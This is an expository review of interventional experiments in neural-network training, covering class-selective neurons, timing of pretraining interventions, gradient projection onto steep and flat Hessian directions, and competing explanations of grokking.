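In an image classifier, some neurons respond mainly to one class, such as dogs. Such neurons are appealing to anyone trying to understand a network, because they seem to have an obvious job. Researchers measure this property with a selectivity index:

SI = (m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the neuron's average activity for its favourite class and r its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has an index of 0.5. The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one.

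Test-time ablations of these neurons gave conflicting results, and like all such tests they could not show what a network needs in order to learn. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the loss during training instead:

loss = usual loss − α × average SI

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. For each value of α, 20 networks were trained with different seeds. The results are for an 18-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes.

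| α | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | Not clearly different from normal |
| +5 | Higher than normal | About 25% |

Even the smallest reward for selectivity lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-10, reducing another network's selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect its accuracy, and a 20-fold reduction lowered accuracy by only about two points.

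A network might avoid the penalty by spreading the same selectivity over combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations they could find, and these also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two layers before the output. The penalty therefore seems to have removed most of the selectivity rather than spreading it out, so networks evidently do not need as much selectivity as they normally learn.

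### Selectivity as a leftover

If networks do as well or better with fewer of these neurons, it is unclear why they learn them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, propose that the neurons are left over from an early stage of training when the network needed them. They studied a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the network's early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply within the first epoch, then fell over the next few epochs, but not to zero.

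They then applied a strong penalty on selectivity (α = −20) in those layers, starting at different times.

| Penalty | Result |
|---|---|
| From epoch 0, never lifted | Clearly worse, with no recovery by epoch 60 |
| From any of epochs 1 to 5, never lifted | Close to normal |
| During the first four epochs only | Back to normal by epoch 20 |

Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selectivity is necessary for successful training during the first epoch. The second row clearly shows that the network hardly needs it afterwards. But the last row, the only one with a true window, counts against the claim that it is necessary during the first epoch. Networks that trained without the early burst of selectivity learned more slowly but then caught up. They may have had a burst after the penalty ended, and tracking their selectivity from that point would show whether they did.

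The penalty may also do harm in other ways when it starts at epoch 0. If average selectivity is 0.3, the penalty adds 6 to the loss, while the usual loss of a network that guesses among 1,000 classes is only 6.9. A network with random weights may therefore spend much of its early training reducing the penalty instead of learning about images. The penalty made little difference at α = −1, and a penalty of that strength from the start improved accuracy in Leavitt and Morcos's networks. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs also made the network worse, as one would expect if any strong disturbance at this stage is harmful. A control run could test this by penalising an unrelated property of the same neurons equally strongly.

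The other evidence that these neurons are useful early comes from ablations at successive checkpoints. In two of the three groups of layers, removing the most selective neurons did more damage in the first epochs than later, while the damage from removing random neurons stayed about the same. But removing random neurons did more damage than removing the selective ones at every checkpoint, so the selective neurons were never especially important in these layers.

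Biderman and colleagues, in their paper on a science of training, accept that selective neurons are vestigial and treat them as a warning against interpreting only finished models. The warning is sound, because most of the selectivity emerges early in training and the finished network doesn't need it. It is less certain that the neurons were ever needed. They could be what Saphra calls a spandrel, a by-product of how training starts. Ranadive and colleagues found that early and late layers represent images similarly at first, and speculate that all the layers learn a crude shortcut together. The shortcut might speed up learning, or it might just be what gradient steps produce in a new network.

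### Timing in language-model pretraining

Language models usually see most of their data only once, so results from image classifiers that train for 200 epochs may not carry over. Two studies tested dropout, a regularisation method that randomly switches off some of a network's signals during training. The *STLM Engineering Report* (2024) found a weak benefit in small language models from applying dropout early and gradually phasing it out. But in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025), models trained without dropout did better on several measures, including BLiMP, even when compared with models that used it only early in training.

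Timing may matter more for safety training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares models that first received safety-related data, including labelled examples of unsafe text, at different points. With ordinary sampling, the safest models started on this data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. With a decoding method that steers the model towards safe text, the earliest start was best. A later start also leaves less time with the safety data, so the comparison changes both timing and amount. A sliding window, which moves the period of exposure without changing its length, would separate the two.

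*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) keeps the duration fixed, though in reinforcement learning instead of pretraining. During training, the model learned to answer questions about videos without relying on what they showed. Researchers took checkpoints from before, during and after this shortcut appeared and trained each for the same number of steps with a penalty against it. The shortcut score fell to 0.60 when the penalty came before the shortcut, but stayed between about 0.78 and 0.88 when the penalty came after. They measured the score while the penalty was still on, so the comparison shows when the penalty works best but not whether its effect lasts.

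The learning rate causes the same difficulty in language models as in the blur experiment. Late checkpoints of some public models, including OLMo, do worse after fine-tuning than earlier ones. They may have lost some ability to learn, but *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026) notes that they also come from a stage with a lower learning rate, and cites work that links their fragility to that decline. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that stronger weight decay in pretraining led to larger gains from fine-tuning. They varied its strength but not its timing, so their results don't show whether stronger decay only early in pretraining would be enough to produce those gains.

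Studies of speech models have looked for critical periods in language learning, with mixed results. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, varied when models started training on a second language and stopped training on their first. They found no clear critical period, and models that started the second language later tended to do better at it. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports that early exposure to a language can leave lasting traces in a model even when no measurable skill remains, and that these traces can help later learning. The model's capacity to change was fixed, so the effect came from the order of its training data.

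## Does learning happen in a few steep directions? Projecting the gradient

Researchers can also edit the gradient step so that the weights move only in chosen directions. Song, Ahn and Yun used this method in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (2024) to test whether a network with many thousands of weights could do nearly all its learning in about ten directions.

### Curvature in every direction

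The Hessian is a table showing how fast the slopes in the gradient change as the weights move. With p weights it has p rows and p columns, and the entry for weights i and j is

Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L / ∂θᵢ∂θⱼ

or the change in the slope for weight i per unit of change in weight j.

A direction is any fixed mixture of weight changes, such as three units up on one weight for every unit down on another. The eigenvectors of the Hessian are directions at right angles to one another, and moving along one of them changes the slope only in that direction. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. When it is large, the loss rises sharply on both sides, as in a narrow ditch. Below, "steep" refers to the directions with the largest eigenvalues and "flat" to all the others, though a flat direction can still slope downhill.

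### The tiny-subspace claim

In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) found that image classifiers have about as many large eigenvalues as there are classes in the data. A network trained on handwritten digits had ten large eigenvalues, but two when the researchers relabelled the digits as odd or even.

Little of the gradient lay along these top eigenvectors at the start of training, but that share soon rose to nearly 1. The subspace they span, meaning all the directions they can combine to form, then changed little over long stretches of training.

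A small step with learning rate η lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient g. If nearly all of g lies in the steep directions, a step using only that part should lower the loss by nearly as much. Gur-Ari and colleagues concluded that learning may happen in a tiny subspace. They had not trained a network using only that part of the gradient, but they proposed doing so and warned that it might alter the course of training.

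### Keeping or removing the steep part

Let P be the projection onto the steep directions, which keeps the part of a vector that lies along the top eigenvectors and discards the rest. Song and colleagues compared normal training with two other update rules:

steep only: θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η P g(t)

flat only: θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η [g(t) − P g(t)]

They recalculated P at every step of steep-only training. They measured alignment as ‖P∇L‖ / ‖∇L‖, the length of the steep part of the gradient divided by the length of the whole gradient.

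| Network | Training data | Steep directions |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 5,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 5,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 1,000 film-review sentences (SST2) | 2 |

Each run began with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on random batches of 50 examples. In all three networks, alignment rose close to 1 after a few steps. The researchers changed the update rule once a running average of the alignment passed 0.95. At that point the convolutional network classified about 53% of its training images correctly and the transformer 69% of its sentences, so both still had much to learn.

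With steep-only updates, the loss stopped falling and in the long run slowly rose, and the weights soon stopped moving further from the switching point. Flat-only updates reduced the loss about as well as normal training did and moved the weights about as far from that point.

The two conditions serve as controls for each other. Both discard part of every update, and the flat-only rule discards more of the update's length. If discarding part of the update were harmful in itself, flat-only training should have done worse.

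Even at an alignment of 0.95, a substantial part of the gradient lies in the flat directions. The steep and flat parts are at right angles, so the flat part's length is √(1 − 0.95²), or about 31%, of the whole gradient's. At an alignment of 0.995, it is about 10%.

Training also stalled when updates followed only the steep directions with another loss function and in two standard image networks, VGG11 and ResNet8. In *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss*, Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2018) had already found a similar result using only the single steepest direction, the top eigenvector. After they had trained a small image classifier for four epochs, following only this direction raised the loss, while removing it from each update left the loss close to normal.

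### An example with two weights

A network with two weights, x and y, is enough to show how most of the gradient can contribute nothing. Let the loss be

L = (100x² + y²) / 2

The curvature is 100 along x and 1 along y, so x is the steep direction. The gradient is (100x, y). At the starting point, x = 0.1 and y = 1, the gradient is (10, 1), and its component along x is 10/√101, or 99.5%, of its length.

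With a learning rate of 0.02, one step gives

x → x − 0.02 × 100x = −x

y → y − 0.02 × y = 0.98y

The steep weight jumps back and forth across the ditch, always at the same height. The flat weight shrinks by 2% a step. After 100 steps, the three update rules give these results.

| Update | x | y | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.1 | 0.133 | 0.509 |
| Steep only | 0.1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| Flat only | 0.1 | 0.133 | 0.509 |

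Removing the 99.5% of the gradient that lies along x doesn't change the loss, but training makes no progress when only that part is kept. The gradient's alignment with x increases during normal training, because the slope along y shrinks while the slope along x keeps a magnitude of 10.

The argument for the tiny subspace fails here because it ignores curvature. The rule η‖g‖² predicts that the first step will lower the loss by 0.02 × 101 = 2.02, which is impossible because the loss is 1 and cannot go below zero. The rule omits the term ½η² gᵀHg, the increase in loss caused by the slope changing during the step.

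| Direction | Predicted fall from the slope | Rise from the curvature | Net fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2.0000 | 2.0000 | 0 |
| y | 0.0200 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 |

Gur-Ari and colleagues stated that their argument assumes the slope stays roughly constant over a step. This assumption holds well along y but not at all along x.

### Where the alignment comes from

The example works only when the learning rate is exactly 2 divided by the largest curvature. Halving the rate to 0.01 brings x to zero in one step, and the whole gradient then points along y. Song and colleagues used rates below this limit in their main experiments, so oscillation of constant size cannot explain the alignment they saw.

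They attribute the alignment to noise, meaning the difference between the gradient from a random batch and the gradient on the full training set. They picture the loss as a valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. Noise keeps pushing the weights a little way up a wall, where the downhill direction points mostly back towards the floor. In the two-weight example, moving x from 0 to only 0.1 restores the 99.5% alignment. Updates restricted to the steep directions can move the weights back to the floor but not along it.

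They tested this by changing the noise. When they switched the digit classifier from small batches to the full training set at step 20,000, alignment fell almost to zero, and the opposite switch restored it just as quickly. The loss and the top eigenvalues changed fairly smoothly through both switches. Using smaller batches or adding random noise to full-batch updates also increased alignment. This is strong evidence that noise causes the alignment at these learning rates, since the researchers changed the noise in both directions, by different methods and by different amounts.

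Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, calculated when noisy updates help in a loss with fixed curvature. For a single direction with curvature λ, at a distance c from the minimum and with gradient noise of variance κ², a step lowers the expected loss only if

η < 2λc² / (λ²c² + κ²)

Without noise, this limit is the familiar 2/λ. Suppose the noise in the two-weight example has a standard deviation of 10 in both directions, and that x has fallen to 0.01 while y is still 1. The limit is then about 0.0002 for x and 0.02 for y. At any learning rate between the two, steep-only steps raise the expected loss and flat-only steps lower it. The limit for x keeps falling as x approaches the floor, because there is less left to correct while the noise stays the same.

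With large learning rates, alignment can arise without noise. Song and colleagues trained the digit classifier on full batches with η = 0.1. The largest eigenvalue rose to about 2/η = 20 and hovered there, a state known as the edge of stability. Alignment rose sharply at the same time, because the weights were bouncing between the walls much as x does in the example. Updates again worked when confined to the flat directions but not when confined to the steep ones.

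### Other optimizers

Sharpness-aware minimisation calculates each gradient at a point slightly uphill from the current weights to find flatter regions, which some researchers associate with better results on new data. Experiments with this method showed the same pattern. The gradient aligned closely with the steep directions, but training made no progress with steep-only updates and normal progress with flat-only ones.

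With momentum, which carries over part of earlier updates, the alignment of the updates was between about 0.5 and 0.8. With Adam, which also adapts the step size for each weight, it was between 0.05 and 0.5. Training only in the steep directions still stalled, but this is weaker evidence for Adam, because the projection discarded most of each update and would be expected to slow training somewhat anyway.

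Song and colleagues suggest that these methods work well because they take larger steps in the flat directions. To compare the methods, they calculated an effective learning rate for each part of the gradient, which is how far the weights moved along that part relative to its length. These rates are averages over the transformer's first 1,000 steps, using full batches.

| Optimizer | Steep part | Flat part |
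|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

Optimizers with higher learning rates in the flat directions tended to train faster. But this is a correlation across a few optimizers that also differ in other ways.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more directly in *BSFA*. They trained a small transformer on film reviews for 4,000 steps, then multiplied the steep or the flat part of each update by a factor between 0.1 and 3. Changing the steep part hardly affected training speed, though larger factors caused more spikes in the loss. Tripling the flat part alone made training much faster, but tripling both parts made it diverge.

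They also tried a practical version on language models with 72 and 134 million parameters. Calculating the Hessian's eigenvectors takes too much compute, so they estimated the steep directions from recent updates. Training was about twice as fast as with AdamW alone. This is evidence for the idea beyond small classifiers, but it is less direct because the method does not isolate the exact Hessian directions.

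### What the steep directions still do

Song and colleagues changed the update rule only after normal training had produced high alignment, so their main experiment does not cover the first steps. Zakarin and Singh (2025) varied the switching point in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*. When they switched a digit classifier to steep-only updates at step 30, it kept improving until about step 50. Flat-only updates were slower than steep-only ones at that stage. So some learning does happen in the steep directions, but in this network it ended within a few dozen steps.

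Good results did not require that early learning. Runs that used flat-only updates from step 0, or switched to them within the first 30 steps, reached the lowest final training losses. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, fully connected networks trained without the steep directions from the start had test accuracies of 37.6% to 39.6% at a learning rate of 0.01, compared with 39.7% for normal training.

Training without the steepest directions worked less well at larger learning rates. At a rate of 0.1, networks trained without their 20 steepest directions scored between 19.9% and 32.5%, compared with 40.8% for normal training, and their loss often diverged. Zakarin and Singh recalculated the directions only every ten steps, from a sample of the data, but this probably doesn't explain the problems, because waiting up to 100 steps had little effect on learning and the size of the sample had little effect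 on accuracy.

They attribute the divergence to growing curvature. In normal training the top eigenvalues rose and then levelled off, but in flat-only training they kept rising, and so did eigenvalues outside the removed directions. In the two-weight example, y would start to bounce with growing swings if its curvature rose above 100. Song and colleagues had found that steep-only updates lowered the top eigenvalues and that flat-only updates raised them faster than normal training did.

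The steep part of the update therefore seems to limit curvature, even though it does little to reduce the loss directly. Projecting it out makes curvature grow. Researchers could test whether that growth causes the divergence by adding a curvature penalty to flat-only training and checking whether training remains stable at high learning rates.

Zakarin and Singh also scaled the steep and flat parts of the gradient separately. Giving the flat part more weight lowered training loss, but test accuracy was best when the steep part had relatively more weight.

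### Two meanings of "bulk"

Song and colleagues call the flat directions the bulk subspace. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, use "the bulk" for something else, so their report that training confined to it fails only appears to contradict Song and colleagues' result.

The training Jacobian is a table of how each final weight responds to a small change in each starting weight. In a network with 4,810 weights, Belrose and Scherlis found about 3,000 directions, which they call the bulk, in which a small change to the starting weights came through training almost unchanged. Moving the weights in these directions hardly affects the network's output on data like its training data, which helps explain why a network trained only in these directions learns nothing.

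The two definitions can classify the same directions in opposite ways. In the two-weight example, y is the bulk by Song and colleagues' definition, because its curvature is low. However, x is the bulk by Belrose and Scherlis's definition, because a change of 0.01 in its starting value is still 0.01 after 100 steps, while the same change in y shrinks to 0.0013. Training only x does fail in this example.

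Successful training in some other small subspace does not show that learning happens in the steep directions either. Song and colleagues cite work in which a ResNet8 learned CIFAR-10 in only 15 dimensions without losing test accuracy. The researchers had chosen those dimensions by recording the weights during a normal run and finding the directions in which they moved most. In Song and colleagues' two-weight example, that method would pick mostly the flat direction.

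## Delayed generalisation: testing rival explanations of grokking

Networks usually get better at new examples while they learn their training examples. In grokking, a network reaches 100% accuracy on its training data long before it does well on new data. The delay separates memorising from generalising, so researchers use it to test what makes a network generalise.

The standard task is modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, 100 + 20 gives 7, because 120 − 113 = 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested them on the rest. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

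Several other things change near that rise, and researchers have proposed each of them as its cause:

- The weight norm falls. This is the overall size of the weights, or the square root of the sum of their squares.
- A circuit that can add any pair of numbers grows inside the network.
- The network's internal signals for examples with the same answer cluster together, a pattern called neural collapse.
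- The loss surface around the weights becomes flatter.

### A circuit that adds by rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles, and gives each possible answer c a score built from terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where k is a whole number that sets the frequency. The cosine is 1 when c is the right answer. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one, but with k = 35 it scores −0.37. The main network combined five frequencies, including k = 35. Removing all five reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

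These test-time ablations are good evidence that the circuit produces the finished network's answers. To track how the circuit formed, the researchers defined two progress measures, numbers that change gradually as a mechanism develops. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain, and excluded loss is the loss without them. Both changed steadily well before test accuracy jumped. The network first memorised the training pairs and then built the circuit. Test accuracy jumped during the final stage, when weight decay removed the memorising parts by shrinking them.

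So the circuit formed gradually, but the measurements don't show what controlled its timing. Weight decay was an obvious candidate, because these networks did not grok without regularisation.

### Holding the weight norm fixed

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, proposed that the weight norm controls the delay. When the norm is large, many settings of the weights fit the training data, but most generalise badly. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the norm to a range where solutions generalise. If nothing else affects the norm after memorisation, the time this takes is

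t = ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ

where w₀ is the norm at the start, w_c the norm at which the network generalises, and γ the rate of shrinkage. Shrinking the norm from 60 to 30 at 0.1% per step takes about 700 steps, and halving the rate doubles the time. In transformers trained on modular addition, the time to generalise was indeed inversely proportional to weight decay across roughly two orders of magnitude.

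Liu and colleagues intervened directly on the norm by rescaling all the weights after every step to keep it constant. When they held it at 0.8 times the usual starting norm, training and test accuracy rose together, so grokking almost disappeared. They also produced delayed generalisation in tasks that don't normally show it, such as recognising handwritten digits and judging film reviews, by starting with unusually large weights and using little training data. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed.

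The norm therefore affects the delay, at least in these networks. The run with a constant norm also shows that a network can generalise without a fall in norm, although the norm in that run was low throughout. In ordinary training the fall looks much more important. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) followed 14 runs with delayed generalisation, and in every one the norm was lower when the network generalised than when it had memorised the data.

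### When rounding stops learning

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found a different reason why networks often fail to grok without weight decay. Their explanation involves the softmax, the formula that turns a network's output scores, or logits, into probabilities. If z is the logit of the right answer, the loss on one example is

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(zₖ − z)), summed over the wrong answers k

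Suppose the right answer has a logit of 25 and the 112 wrong answers all have logits of 0. The sum is then 112 × e⁻²⁵, or about 0.0000000016, and the true loss is about the same. But computers usually store these numbers in a 32-bit format, in which neighbouring values close to 1 are about 0.0000001 apart. The total inside the logarithm therefore rounds to 1. The loss and the gradient on the right answer's logit both become exactly zero, so the example stops pushing that logit up. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

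To test whether softmax collapse stops generalisation, researchers changed the numerical precision of the softmax. They trained networks with two hidden layers on modular addition without weight decay. At some dataset sizes, the networks started to generalise and then stopped when softmax collapse began. With 64-bit numbers, the logits in the example could differ by about 41 before the loss rounded to zero. Collapse came later and test accuracy rose further. With 16-bit numbers, collapse came earlier and test accuracy was lower. The intervention is unusually clean because it leaves the data, the architecture and the formula for the loss unchanged.

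With small training sets, even 64-bit numbers did not prevent collapse for long enough. The researchers therefore replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1 / (1 − x) if x < 0

With this version, called StableMax, the right answer in the example gets a probability of 26 / (26 + 112), or 19%, instead of almost 100%. The loss is still large and the network keeps learning. Networks trained with StableMax grokked without regularisation, both on modular arithmetic and on the task of deciding whether a few chosen bits contain an odd number of ones. Their weight norms rose substantially as they grokked.

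In another test, the researchers took a network that was starting to generalise and multiplied the right answer's logit by zero from epoch 6,000 onwards. Test accuracy stopped improving, as it does in softmax collapse. But this also changes the probabilities of all the wrong answers, and therefore their gradients, so it is weaker evidence than the change in precision.

### Removing the part that only lengthens the weights

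Softmax collapse explains why learning can stop, but not why the logits become so large. Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss by scaling up all its logits by the same factor, which leaves its predictions unchanged. In many networks, scaling up all the weights together does this. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorisation, the updates pointed largely in the direction that scales up the weights.

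They removed this part with a projection, as in the experiments on steep and flat directions. If g is the gradient and θ the weights, the new update uses

g⊥ = g − [(θ · g) / (θ · θ)] θ

For example, if θ = (3, 4) and g = (−2, −1), then θ · g = −10 and θ · θ = 25, so g⊥ = (−0.8, 0.6). The discarded part, (−1.2, −1.6), would only have lengthened the weight vector. With this projection, a transformer reached 100% test accuracy on modular subtraction within 400 steps, without first overfitting.

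The projection also keeps the weight norm almost constant when steps are small, so this experiment resembles the one in *Omnigrok*. The result fits both the explanation based on growing logits and the one based on the weight norm.

The StableMax runs are the clearest evidence that grokking doesn't require a falling norm, and they show that it doesn't require weight decay either. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) cites *When Data Falls Short* (2025) as another example of grokking with a rising norm and no weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple statistical model where the same delay can occur without weight decay. But weight decay may still cause grokking in the runs that use it. Prieto and colleagues regard it as the most reliable way to produce grokking, and suggest that it works by limiting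 the growth of the logits.

### A larger norm means a longer wait

Truong and colleagues tested whether the norm affects when networks generalise. They first trained networks normally on addition with 59 numbers and recorded the norm at which the networks generalised. In new runs, they waited until the network had memorised the training data, then held the norm at a chosen multiple of that value for the rest of training. Each condition had 16 seeds.

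| Norm, relative to its value when normal runs generalise | Median steps until the network generalises |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks generalised at every norm tested, so generalisation did not require the norm to fall below any of these values. Over most of the range, the time to generalise grew roughly as e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the relative norm, so adding 0.1 to ρ about doubled the delay. With ρ = 1.30, no run generalised in the first 20,000 steps. Researchers who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that a high norm prevents grokking rather than delaying it.

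The run at 1.00 is a good matched control because its weights were also rescaled at every step, yet it generalised at about the normal time. Rescaling the weights once and then letting them change freely also made little difference. At low norms, however, the speedup was no greater than stronger weight decay would have produced.

The effect was much weaker in a transformer with layer normalisation, which rescales internal signals and so makes the size of many weights irrelevant. Holding one group of weights at a high norm delayed grokking by at most a factor of two. So the norm seems to matter mainly where it sets the size of the network's outputs. Large transformers normally include some form of normalisation, so the timing law may not apply to them.

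### Suppressing neural collapse

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, tested the two remaining candidates. In full neural collapse, the signals entering the last layer are identical for all training examples in a class, and the class averages are equally far apart. The researchers measured clustering with

NCC = Σ (V_c + V_d) / (2 ‖μ_c − μ_d‖²), summed over pairs of different classes c and d

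where μ_c is the average signal for class c and V_c measures how much the signals vary around it. A low value means tight, well-separated clusters.

When a two-layer transformer grokked modular arithmetic, this measure began to fall during memorisation, while flatness changed sharply only near the rise in test accuracy. This suggests that clustering is not enough for generalisation, but something else could have caused both changes.

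Han and colleagues intervened by training the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a loss that rewarded a higher NCC. Clustering weakened steadily over 250 epochs, and the angles between class averages moved away from the even spacing of full collapse. Validation accuracy (accuracy on images held out of training) was about 78%, the same as in normal runs, and flatness hardly changed. The pattern was consistent across three seeds. The abstract also mentions encouraging collapse, but the experiments only suppress it.

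This is fairly strong evidence that a classifier can reach that accuracy without neural collapse. It is less clear whether the result extends to better classifiers. With data augmentation and a modified network, accuracy rose to 94%, but the same intervention no longer prevented clustering, and a stronger version of it made training unstable.

### Pushing networks towards sharp solutions

Ordinary measures of flatness have a problem. If a network's last layer receives signals twice as large and its weights are half as large, its outputs are the same, but the curvature along those weights is four times as high. Relative flatness avoids this by combining curvature with the size of the weights:

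κ = Σ (w_s · w_t) Tr(H_st), summed over all pairs of rows s and t

Here w_s is a row of the last layer's weights, H_st is the part of the Hessian for rows s and t, and Tr adds up the entries on its diagonal. A low κ means a flat solution, despite the name. In the experiments, Han and colleagues used a simpler formula that is never lower than κ at a minimum of the loss:

κ̂ = ‖W‖² ‖φ‖² (1 − Σ p_c²)

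W is the last layer's weights, φ the signals entering that layer, and p_c the probability the network gives to class c.

They then subtracted λκ̂ from the loss to reward sharp solutions. To keep training stable, they fixed the length of φ at 1 and capped the norm of W. After 150 or 200 epochs, they removed the λκ̂ term.

| Network | Data | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with the reward for sharpness | Reward removed at epoch |
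|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 78% | 60% | 200 |
| Small vision transformer | ImageNet-100 photographs | 42% | 38% | 150 |
| TinyBERT | SST-5 film reviews | 44% | 38% | 150 |
| DistilGPT2 | SST-5 film reviews | 45% | 37% | 150 |

Training accuracy still approached 100% in every case. After the researchers removed the reward, validation accuracy rose to about its normal level. They conclude that relative flatness is necessary for good generalisation.

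Removing the reward did not isolate its effect, because other settings changed at the same time. For ResNet-18, the researchers also raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, then lowered it gradually, and added weight decay. Any of these changes might have contributed to the recovery. A control run should make the same changes but keep the reward.

The reward also changes more than flatness. For ResNet-18, W was capped at 50, and with ten classes the last factor in κ̂ can be at most 0.9, so κ̂ could be at most 50² × 0.9 = 2,250. It was 2,210 just before the researchers removed the reward, so the last layer's weights must have been almost at the cap, and the probabilities used to calculate κ̂ almost evenly spread across the classes. The vision transformer was even closer to its maximum, at 22,213 out of 22,275.

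So the reward produced large weights and unsure predictions, either of which might reduce accuracy on new images. The experiments on the weight norm make large weights a particularly plausible cause. The reward was also very strong. At λ = 0.01, its term in the ResNet-18 loss had a magnitude of about 22, while guessing among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. A matched control could hold the last layer's weights at the cap without rewarding sharpness. Han and colleagues checked that the cap and the fixed signal length did not affect normal training, but a cap does not force the weights to become large.

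One of their own results also counts against the claim that flatness is necessary. When they reduced λ to 0.001, training still produced a sharp solution, but its accuracy was only slightly below 78%, so this kind of sharpness can evidently coexist with near-normal generalisation.

### Why collapse leads to flatness

Neural collapse and flatness often occur together, and Han and colleagues proved a result that helps explain why. Suppose a network with k classes has fully collapsed, each class average is a distance M from the overall average, and the last layer's weights point towards the class averages with a scale a. The right answer's logit then exceeds every other logit by

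aM² k / (k − 1)

and, once a is large, relative flatness is at most about

a² k³ M⁴ exp(−aM² k / (k − 1))

As a grows, the exponential shrinks much faster than a² grows. With ten classes and M = 1, the limit is about 1.5 when a = 10 but only 0.00009 when a = 20.

Collapse alone therefore does not guarantee flatness, as the researchers acknowledge. Training must also keep increasing the logits, which it usually does because larger logits reduce the loss. The proof also holds only if the average signals are not too far from zero.

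The same formula shows why flatness is not enough for generalisation. A network in softmax collapse gives the right training answers a probability of almost 1, so κ̂ is almost zero, even if the network has only memorised them. Han and colleagues accept that flatness predicts generalisation only when the network's internal signals for the training data are representative of new data.

### Losing a skill by shrinking the dataset

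*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete. A circuit is more efficient if it produces larger logits for a given weight norm. The network learns the memorising circuit first because it is quicker to learn. But if the generalising circuit is more efficient, weight decay gradually strengthens it and weakens the memorising one. On this account, the total norm falls because the more efficient circuit replaces the less efficient one.

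A memorising circuit needs a larger weight norm for each extra training example, but a circuit that performs addition does not. If memorising needs 2 units of squared norm per example and the addition circuit needs 1,000 units in total, the addition circuit needs less once there are more than 500 examples. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size.

"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" predicted that a network which had already grokked would lose its ability to generalise if training continued on a dataset well below the critical size. Experiments in the paper confirmed this effect, which it called ungrokking. The paper also predicted that datasets close to the critical size could lead to semi-grokking, a delayed rise to only moderate test accuracy. In one run, test accuracy levelled off at 83%.

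Ungrokking is a surprising prediction because the smaller dataset can consist entirely of examples that the network already gets right, so training on the usual loss should hardly change it. Ordinary forgetting typically happens when a network trains on new examples. The theory also predicts that there should be a sharp change around the critical dataset size and that the strength of weight decay should not affect how much test accuracy the network finally loses.

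Later work gives weak support to the idea of a critical training-set size. Liu and colleagues had put this size at about 25% of all pairs for addition with 113 numbers. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026), no network trained on 25% of the pairs generalised within the time allowed, but some might have done so with longer training.

### A successful prediction compared with an intervention

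Shrinking the dataset is an intervention that shows the amount of data affects whether a network keeps its ability to generalise. But it does not directly change the efficiency of either circuit. The evidence for the efficiency explanation is mainly that it predicted an effect that, as far as its authors knew, nobody had reported. Another theory might explain the same effect afterwards. The *Omnigrok* account, for example, also implies a minimum amount of data for generalisation.

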